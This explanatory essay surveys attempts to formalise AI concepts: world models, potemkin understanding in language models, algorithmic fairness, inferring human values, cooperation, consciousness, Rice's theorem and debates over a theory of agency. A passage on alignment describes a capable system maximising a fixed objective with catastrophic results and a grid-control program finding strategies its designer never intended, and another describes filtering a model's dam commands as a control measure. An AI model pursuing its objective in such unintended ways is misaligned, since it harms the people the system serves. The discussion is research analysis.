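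Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the original network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated random code for each one. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never learned this well. A probe of its codes could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network can't calculate distances or forces without accurate positions.

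Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, and added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they show the planet's location and approximate velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse predicted orbits more accurately than applying Newton's laws, because it was less sensitive to noise.

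So a standard transformer can represent Newton's force if its design encourages it to. But this test differs from the one in 2025. The sun has the same mass in all these orbits, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which both networks receive. The probe shows that one network had already calculated the force in an easily readable form. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether that network would apply the law to a new task, as the earlier definition requires. A network that represents ellipses has learned something true about orbits, so its low score for force is a failure only if it was supposed to learn Newton's law.

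### Potemkin understanding

Exams rely on people misunderstanding concepts in predictable ways, so that a few questions are enough to find a mistake. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get haikus wrong in a consistent way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption mathematically precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which any interpretation a human might have must match *f*\* everywhere if it matches *f*\* on those questions. A language model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name comes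 from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades built to look like real villages.

To measure this, they used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of the later tasks a model gets wrong for concepts it defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions they doubled the share, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. If a model gets 50 out of 200 such questions wrong, its rate is 0.5.

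The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. Their average potemkin rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The rate for recognising examples is twice the error rate, so the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

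By the paper's own reasoning, such a result counts against both the model, which has misapplied the concept, and the test, because asking for a definition has turned out to be a poor way to examine language models. But the researchers also assume that people who can define a concept can use it, and they support this only with examples of mistakes they think such people wouldn't make. Many students can recite a definition that they can't apply. In reply to a similar worry, the researchers simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that passing them predicted later success only modestly better than a correct definition alone.

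The evidence on newer models comes from different tasks, so it can't show how much these rates have changed. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined how models plan their bids in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. GPT-5 formally derived this rule in 55 per cent of its plans and always bid correctly when it did. Claude Sonnet 5 formally derived a rule in 43 per cent of its plans, but in 145 of those plans it was the rule for an auction in which winners pay their own bid. With four bidders and an item worth $40, that rule gives a bid of $30 instead of $40. Both models applied the rules they derived, and Claude's errors came from choosing the wrong rule.

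*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tests three GPT and three Claude models on problems in both formal and scientific wording. Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer in every formal case and Claude Sonnet 5 in 92 per cent. The scientific wording affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, though the two families differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. Good performance on the formal version of a problem therefore does not reliably predict performance on other versions.

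### Do the tests agree?

In the taxi study, every network scored nearly perfectly on legal turns but poorly on compression. The two tests disagree because the first is too easy. Disagreements between tests that are all meant to be demanding are harder to explain.

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. They then gave the networks small sets of arbitrary labels for boards, and checked whether each network made the same prediction for identical boards reached by different moves, and different predictions for different boards. Separately, they trained the networks to judge which colour had more pieces. The transformer's results, with and without its earlier training on Othello games, were as follows:

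| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction (1 is perfect) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different predictions (1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Correct about which colour has more pieces | 75% | 96% |

Learning to play Othello made the transformer slightly worse at using the board by the first two measures, but much better by the third. One reason may be that the trained transformer tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves, which is a useful shortcut for predicting moves.

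Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the first two measures also do better on new tasks like the third. They report correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but don't say whether these are positive or negative. Their tables cover ten networks (five designs, each with and without Othello training). Combining the two scores by the formula in their text and recalculating the correlations with accuracy gives almost exactly the published sizes, but all three are negative: −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. At least with this formula, then, networks with better scores tend to do worse on the new tasks. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlations remain negative without it.

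Two measures in the potemkin study conflict in a similar way. To find out whether models misunderstand concepts consistently, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or non-example of a concept and later to classify what it had produced. They also had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them both correctly and slightly wrongly, and grade the answers. They call the rate of unexpected grades, again doubled, a lower bound on the potemkin rate. Both procedures measure how often a model disagrees with itself, but Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 on the first and 0.86 on the second, while Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 and 0.36. Across all nine models tested, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative correlation, but the results give no evidence that the two procedures measure the same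 thing.

The second procedure agrees better with the original test of recognising examples, with a correlation of about 0.56 across the seven models tested with both. However, Gemini's supposed lower bound of 0.86 is well above its rate of 0.54 on the original test. This isn't a contradiction, because the two tests used different questions, but it means a potemkin rate describes a model on a particular set of questions.

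Chen and colleagues allow for several kinds of understanding, and a system can have one without another. Some of these disagreements between tests may therefore reflect real differences between kinds of understanding, but others may come from faulty measurements. Researchers need to check the tests against one another, as physicists did with mercury and gas thermometers. The clock-addition network would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how it gets its answers and could find out which test was wrong if two disagreed.

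## Which concepts resist formalisation, and why?

Some of the definitions so far fit their concepts badly. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the observer's frame, and epistemic logic describes only people who know every consequence of what they know. A poor fit can have several causes, which call for different responses. If one word covers two concepts, we can define each separately, but a better formula won't help if people disagree about which cases a word applies to.

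### Fairness

Some American courts use computer programs to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one of these programs, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants "high-risk" nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its ratings meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of the people it rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

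Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings can be correct, because they concern different quantities. Precision is the share of high-risk people who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. If *p* is the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, then

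false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| All people rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
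| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program treats the groups equally by two measures, but non-reoffenders in the first group are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the second. If high-risk people serve three years and others serve one, non-reoffenders in the first group serve almost four months longer on average. The programmers could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5 per cent and keep the same precision, but the program would then miss 80 per cent of that group's reoffenders. When base rates differ, a program can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups only if it never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

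In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica found follows arithmetically from the difference in base rates. This doesn't show that the ratings were fair. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which we can't define with statistics.

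Dividing "fairness" into separate concepts leaves a real conflict, because a court has to use one set of ratings, whereas Carnap's division of "confirmation" dissolved a paradox. Definitions of deception also differ on whether it requires intention, but researchers can use both side by side. For fairness, the mathematics still shows that nobody will find a definition that includes both demands, which years of argument about the word might not have established.

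### Human values

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's values from her behaviour. It represents her values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the function that best explains what she does. But her behaviour also depends on how well she pursues what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

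"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Such a planner is absurd, so we might hope to exclude it by choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour.

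Simplicity doesn't solve the problem. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R). Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(−(−R)) = *p*(R).

A chess player who usually wins may want to win and be good at it, or she may want to lose and be terrible at it. Both explanations predict every move equally well. The second takes hardly any more bits to describe, since it only adds two minus signs.

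Other wrong explanations are probably simpler than the true one. For example, we could say that the person gets one point for doing whatever she does. Shah used the same method to describe a twitching robot as a utility maximiser. This explanation is only slightly longer than a description of her policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to generate the policy. The true explanation probably takes many more bits, since it has to include the size of each of her biases, which can vary with the situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is more complex, but they don't prove it. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since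 someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, though the designer would have to know that explanation already.

More observation wouldn't help, because the observer in these proofs already knows what the person would do in every situation. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable desire or an understandable mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. People don't share all of these assumptions, though. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

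Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, are more optimistic about what an observer can learn once she has assumed a planner. Several reward functions may still fit the observed behaviour, but this is harmless if the same actions are best under all of them. Mistakes can even reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose a man chooses drinks with probabilities proportional to e^utility. If he picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth 1 unit more to him. If he never made mistakes, he would always pick tea, and his choices would not show how much more he valued it.

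The remaining ambiguity can matter when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter's bus takes the river road on half of all days and the motorway on the other half, and her choices show that the ride is worth 1 to her on average. Each route might be worth 1, or the river road might be worth 10 and the motorway −8. As long as she can't tell in advance which route the bus will take, both explanations predict the same choices. If the company closes the river route, the ride is worth 1 on the first explanation and −8 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different effects from before, an inferred reward function can be wrong in almost any way. Observing people in several environments reduces this problem.

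Small inaccuracies in the assumed planner can also matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting error on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observer misjudges how often a noisy chooser makes mistakes, the inferred ranking is still right. But if she is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

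An observer can avoid assuming a planner if she has examples of behaviour with known rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward. On simulated robotics tasks, the network inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were poor. This works for a robot arm because the researchers chose its goal. Nobody has a list of people's true values to train on, so whoever labels the examples has to supply the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary.

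*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values form a hierarchy, and that a single scale of numbers loses this structure. This objection would also apply even if we could identify the utility function exactly. For example, a utility function may rank walking to work above taking the bus without recording whether the person walks for her health or to save money.

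### Cooperation and alignment

A concept may also resist formalisation because the cases it covers have too little in common. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, an online essay whose author claims only low confidence in its argument, suggests cooperation as an example. People first used the word for some practice that made their dealings go better, then for similar practices, and then for practices similar to those. Which cases the word now covers therefore depends partly on accidents of history. A formula that matched every case would have to include those accidents, so it couldn't be short.

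Cooperation is hard to define simply. If it means maximising joint welfare, it includes two people who each do their best and never meet. If we also require them to interact, it still includes a rich man whom the state forces to give money to the poor. It is also unclear whether to count members of the mafia, who help one another but harm everyone else.

A commenter on the essay proposes that cooperation means playing a Pareto-better equilibrium, one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it. Hunting stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both do it, and nothing to a hunter who does it alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hare or for both to hunt stag. Both are better off hunting stag, so the definition correctly counts that as cooperation.

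In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both betray. The only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, so the definition excludes mutual silence, the textbook example of cooperation. If the same two prisoners face the choice repeatedly with no fixed end, mutual silence can be an equilibrium, and the definition then counts it as cooperation.

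The essay recommends defining cooperation in one setting and extending the definition only where it still captures what we meant. It warns that some game theorists are so used to Nash equilibrium that they think it clever to betray an identical copy of themselves, even though the copy would do the same. Another commenter says that instead of trying to define the fuzzy concept, we should look for a nearby exact concept that works better, as mathematicians did with "function" and "polyhedron". The essay's author accepts this suggestion, which is close to Carnap's view, but adds that the new concept will probably leave out some of what we wanted.

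An informal concept may also have several good exact versions. There are fewer even numbers than whole numbers if we compare sets by whether one contains the other, but equally many if we compare them by pairing off their members. Mathematicians use both comparisons and don't argue about which is correct.

The history of a word can't show that no simple definition exists. "Fish" also had a messy history, but zoologists still found that many of the animals it covered had a great deal in common. The essay doesn't establish whether the same is true of cooperation, which depends on how people and other systems interact.

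Its author thinks that human values are much fuzzier than cooperation, because evolution could have produced many different ones. This would make it hard to define alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, express the difficulty in bits. An objective can't contain more information about a designer's preferences than the designer supplied. If she answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions from a fixed list, the objective contains at most 10,000 bits about what she wants.

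Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed objective concerning outcomes produces catastrophic results unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information. The conditions describe a world in which pursuing an arbitrary goal very effectively does far more damage than acting at random. The researchers also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. In one of their examples, a program runs an energy grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing tests. Those rewards may describe a well-run grid accurately enough for a program that can only make ordinary changes, but not for one that can find strategies the designer never considered.

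This argument assumes, without proving, that human preferences are too complex to write down. Maier, Maier and David (2025) similarly claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can in practice translate a developer's intentions perfectly into a formal objective. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that the task has been difficult so far.

### Consciousness

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives consciousness an exact definition. According to Closer to Truth's *Tononi's Integrated Information Theory*, it starts from properties that are supposed to be essential to every experience, such as unity. It translates each property into a requirement on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much information a whole system has about its own past and future beyond what its separate parts have.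 The theory equates Φ with the amount of consciousness.

A simplified calculation for two switches shows how Φ works. Suppose that every second each switch takes the state the other one just had. If they are now on and off, they must have been off and on a second ago, so the pair's present state gives 2 bits of information about its past. One switch's present state gives no information about that switch's own past. The pair therefore gives 2 bits that the separate switches don't, and Φ is 2. If each switch instead keeps its own state, the pair still gives 2 bits, but each switch gives one of them, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for a camera's sensor, however detailed the picture, because its light detectors don't affect one another.

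To calculate Φ for larger systems, we have to find the division into parts that loses the least information. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide even 100 elements into two groups, so nobody can calculate Φ directly for a brain.

Scott Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) objects that some very simple systems have an enormous Φ. Counting connections gives a rough idea of why. Dividing a square grid of 100 by 100 simple elements in half cuts 100 connections between neighbours, and dividing a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cuts 1,000. A large enough grid can therefore have a higher Φ than a brain, even if it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that integrated information theory implies that a grid with ten times your brain's Φ has ten times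 as much consciousness as you. He also asks what an "amount" of consciousness is supposed to be.

In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi agreed that a large grid would be conscious. He suggested that Aaronson stare at a blank wall. Someone who does this experiences an expanse of space even though almost nothing is happening, and parts of the brain that seem to support this experience are arranged like grids. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), including Tononi, argue that science shouldn't restrict itself to explaining objective properties such as behaviour. They think a theory of consciousness has to account for what experience is like, and that behaviour and brain activity are tools for studying it.

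Aaronson replied that Tononi uses intuition selectively. In *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, he notes that Tononi counts the cerebellum's low Φ as a success because most people assume that this part of the brain is unconscious. But when intuition suggests that a grid is unconscious, Tononi says that we should ignore it. This is a fair criticism, though the two cases aren't quite alike. People who have lost their cerebellum can tell us that they are still conscious, and we have no comparable evidence about grids.

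People could trust a thermometer over their own sense of a heated room because its readings matched what they felt in countless other cases, such as ice and boiling water. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, observes that we have no independent "consciousness-meter" to check a theory's predictions. We do agree on some cases, such as that a person is conscious when awake and not in dreamless sleep, but they all concern humans or animals much like us. Two theories could give the same answer in every one of these cases and different answers about grids, and we wouldn't know which was wrong. More precise mathematics wouldn't tell us whether Tononi has discovered something surprising about grids or his definition has failed.

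### Rice's theorem

Even if everyone accepts a definition, there may be no general way to check which systems meet it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

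The proof uses the halting problem. Consider the property of never outputting "open all gates", which we might want in a program that controls a dam. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program has this property. To find out whether some program P stops on an input *x*, we write a program Q that runs P on *x*, discarding any output from P, and then outputs "open all gates". Q outputs the command exactly when P stops on *x*. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, which no program can do in general. A similar construction works for every other property that the theorem covers.

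The definition is still exact despite the theorem, and we can still prove things about particular programs. If the only commands a program can output are "open gate 1" and "close gate 1", anyone who reads it can prove that it never outputs "open all gates". A checker can also return "don't know", and if engineers use only the programs it approves, they will reject some safe programs but won't accept a dangerous one.

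Rice's theorem applies to many definitions of AI concepts. If understanding addition means giving the right answer to every sum, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it understands addition. The theorem doesn't apply to definitions based on a system's internal workings, such as Freeborn's, because two programs with the same outputs can work differently inside. Those definitions may still be impossible to check in general for other reasons, just as no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description of every string.

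Rice's theorem is also less relevant to neural networks than people sometimes suppose. An image classifier always stops after a fixed number of steps and can receive only finitely many different images, so a program could in principle test all of them. But there are 2^24,576 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so in practice the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

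The behaviour of a language model that can write and run programs, with as much memory as it needs, can be as hard to predict as that of any program. Developers who want a guarantee about such a system can restrict what it can do. For example, if every command to a dam has to pass through a short program that blocks "open all gates", engineers don't need to prove anything about the model to prove that this command never reaches the gates.

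## Should a simple theory of agency be expected at all?

Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 60-kilogram skater moving at 3 metres per second grabs a stationary 40-kilogram child, they move off together at 1.8 metres per second, because their total momentum stays the same. Evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to have. Biologists need the concept, but they can't calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

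In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. He used the term "realism about rationality" for the view that it is more like momentum, and that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. People with this view also tend to think that there is an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo didn't claim that these ideas were all false. But brains and neural networks, the only examples of intelligence we have, are messy. People can solve problems their ancestors never faced, which might suggest a simple underlying principle, but Ngo pointed out that animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

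The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that an abstract theory of evolution is possible, even though no simple equation describes a particular species. If one variant of an animal leaves 10 per cent more offspring than another, the ratio of their numbers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The faster-growing variant, starting at 1 per cent of the population, is in the majority after 49 generations. For intelligence, Kosoy pointed to computational learning theory, which includes PAC learning.

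Ngo accepted learning theory as some evidence for realism, but he doubted that an abstract theory would be of much use. We can learn from a theory of evolution that species evolve faster when there are predators, but not how to build a better bird. Similarly, we might learn from a theory of intelligence that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, which wouldn't help anyone make an AI system safe. The calculation above has this weakness, since it takes the 10 per cent advantage as given and can't be used to predict whether a longer beak would provide it. Expected-utility theory also takes utilities as given.

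Kosoy thought birds were a misleading example because nobody designed them. Engineers who design cars rely on mechanics and thermodynamics, especially when even rare explosions are unacceptable. Tests alone are a poor way to rule out rare failures. To be 95 per cent sure that a car explodes on fewer than one trip in a million, a company would need about three million trips without an explosion.

Kosoy hopes for progress in AI similar to that in cryptography, her closest comparison. In the 1960s, cryptography had little theory that helped anyone design a cipher. Today cryptographers can prove, for some ciphers, that anyone who broke them could also factor very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the security of many systems now depends on a few conjectures that mathematicians have studied for decades.

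The comparison with cryptography is encouraging, but cryptographers can discard any cipher they can't analyse, while AI developers mostly train a network first and try to understand it afterwards. Even by Kosoy's account, learning theory has played only a minor role in deep learning, where some algorithms are adapted from simpler ones that have guarantees. A simple theory would be most useful to developers willing to build only what it covers.

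### The comparison with biology

The argument resumed in February 2026 with *We are confused about agency*, an essay by Cole Wyeth, one of Hutter's doctoral students. The title is a common phrase among researchers who want to delay AI development until certain mathematical work is done. Wyeth objects to the word "confused" because it implies that we lack the concepts to discuss agency. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already study agency with shared tools such as probability, and he thinks this knowledge is very likely enough to make most of the concepts we need precise. He is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word.

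He compares agency to life. All organisms are subject to natural selection and the laws of thermodynamics, and they share features such as DNA. But they also work by many different mechanisms, which no short theory describes. On this view, agents face similar problems and often solve them in similar ways, and we should expect some general principles but no single formula. One participant in the discussion calls agents "an empirical cluster" of systems that learn and plan, and doubts that the cluster has a sharp edge. He counts an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, but thinks it is almost never useful to regard all of humanity over the past thousand years as one.

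Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that people could have said the same about biology before Darwin. After Carl Linnaeus classified the species in the eighteenth century, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over. Even in 1900, biologists didn't know that genes form networks in which they switch one another on and off. Wyeth considered whether his own standard would have led him to accept Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of 1809, which explained adaptation but was largely wrong. He suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

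Philosophers call a category a "natural kind" if its members have enough in common to support general laws. A commenter on another essay, *Agency is not a natural kind*, argues that agency may be as much a natural kind as many concepts in biology are. That seems a reasonable standard, but it doesn't settle Wyeth's dispute. Biological mechanisms vary greatly, but a simple principle, natural selection, explains why they suit their purposes. The variety was obvious long before anyone found the principle, so the variety among agents doesn't show that we already have all the principles we need.

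Wyeth also argues that a theory of agency in particular would keep growing, because agents invent theories and then use them. A complete account of how a good forecaster works, for example, would have to include all the statistics she might find useful. Benson-Tilsen agrees that some of the complexity will never go away. But a laptop's operating system also has to be complicated, because it deals with a keyboard, a screen, a network and much else. Engineers still understand it well because they built it in layers on a few principles.

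### Paradigms and anomalies

Researchers often describe the study of agency as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In 1962 Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and model solutions that its practitioners share. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each argue from their own foundations, as students of light did before Newton. After the field adopts one, most scientists work on puzzles that the paradigm defines. If enough of these puzzles resist every attempt to solve them, the anomalies may lead the field to adopt a new paradigm.

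In *Pre-paradigmatic*, the research group Dovetail uses that term for agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents with AI safety in mind. Researchers in this field roughly agree on which problems matter, but not on concepts or methods, so much of Dovetail's work is looking for definitions. Alex Altair finds the group's plans hard to put in a clear order, and in *About this wiki* he gives the field's pre-paradigmatic state as one reason for describing them in linked pages. The online essay *Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", contrasts the field with both. Scientists have observations that a theory must explain, and mathematicians can derive theorems from axioms that describe nothing real. A definition of agency has to fit something real, but nobody can prove that it does, as Carnap said of explications in general.

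One of Wyeth's critics argued that the field does have a paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, and that its anomalies suggest a much better one remains to be found. He compared Wyeth to a physicist before Einstein who saw no confusion about space and time because many equations already used them successfully. Wyeth answered that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, and that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't happen this way. The critic then accepted that his argument relied on there being a clean new theory to find.

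This critic seems to be Ngo himself, since another commenter calls him Richard. If so, he has become much more hopeful since 2018. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he also writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", and that we can therefore learn something about the design of AI from evidence in economics and politics.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether an anomaly requires a new paradigm, as two small errors in the predicted positions of planets show. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit was also turning faster than the theory predicted, by 43 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, but nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein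 explained the difference with a new theory of gravity.

Expected-utility theory has anomalies, such as Allais's choices and the problems of embedded agents. Theorists have dealt with some of them by adding to the theory, for example by replacing a single probability function with a set of them. The anomalies show that the theory is incomplete as an account of real agents, but not whether its replacement would be one elegant theory or, as Wyeth expects, several separate theories.

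### Does the theory of ideal agents help?

Another commenter said that a theory of bounded agents should reproduce the theory of ideal agents in the limit, just as Einstein's mechanics reduces to Newton's at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this doesn't prove that a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

He is right, because a theory can meet the condition without being clean. A catalogue could list, for every program size, the chess program of that size that plays best. As the size grows, the programs approach perfect play, which we can define in a few lines. The catalogue therefore has the correct limit, but its programs may have nothing else in common.

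The condition is also weaker evidence here than in physics. At the Earth's orbital speed, Einstein's formula for momentum differs from Newton's by about five parts in a billion. Astronomers had tested Newton's laws at such speeds for two centuries, so any new theory had to agree with those laws there. Nobody has observed an unbounded agent, so a theory that matches expected-utility theory in the limit agrees only with another theory, and there are no data to check either against. The limit is also in dispute, since evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem however much time the agent has to think.

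Cryptography, which Kosoy used for a different purpose, is a good test case. In the 1940s Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power only if the key is at least as long as the message. Against attackers with limited computing power, a 256-bit key seems to be enough for a file of any ordinary size. As the attacker's power grows without limit, the short key fails and the modern theory agrees with Shannon's, as the commenter would require. But the most important modern discovery, public-key encryption, lets people who have never shared a secret communicate secretly, and it is impossible against an unlimited attacker, so a theorist who studied only the limit would never have found it. The existence of a fairly clean theory of bounded systems in cryptography supports the commenter's optimism, but the theory's main ideas didn't come from studying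 the limit.

Ngo had made a related point in 2020. He argued that one animal can be fitter than another, but that "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and he doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining animals that live forever or have infinitely many young. "Perfect rationality", he suggested, might be equally meaningless. He recommended first studying how actual minds and networks function, as physicists did with electricity. They could calculate current from voltage and resistance decades before they discovered the electron. The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes further, arguing that we should give up trying to describe an ideal agent and study the varied forms of bounded agency on their own terms.

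That seems too strong, because idealised theories have sometimes led to useful methods. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* (2025), Wyeth points out that some reinforcement learning algorithms have guarantees only under strict assumptions, but still work reasonably well when a task, such as controlling a robot, slightly violates them. Engineers also got a practical way to set the learning rate from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Wyeth thinks theories up to about the level of AIXI are practical tools for understanding advanced AI. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes making the theory of AIXI the field's central paradigm and turning informal complaints about AIXI, such as its separation from its environment, into exact problems within that theory.

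### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's programme

The longest attempt to find a theory of this kind took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote its technical agenda in 2014. They argued that people shouldn't trust a machine more intelligent than themselves merely because it had done well in tests, and that designers would need a theory of why it was reliable. The part of the agenda on the design of reliable agents asked four questions:

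- How should an agent model a world that contains the agent itself?
- How should it choose, given its beliefs and goals?
- How should it assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted?
- How can it trust a successor that is more intelligent than it is?

The programme produced exact results on some of these, including reflective oracles in 2015 and logical induction in 2016. *Embedded Agency*, which the institute first published online in 2018, mainly described what nobody yet understood. It reorganised the questions and added the problem of conflict between an agent's own parts.

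People disagreed about the programme from the start. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. It gave $3.75 million the following year, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a sceptic pointed out that the programme depended on three claims: that there was more to learn about ideal agents, that this knowledge would help people build AI systems they understood better, and that it would arrive in time to affect real systems. The best argument he could find for these claims was realism about rationality.

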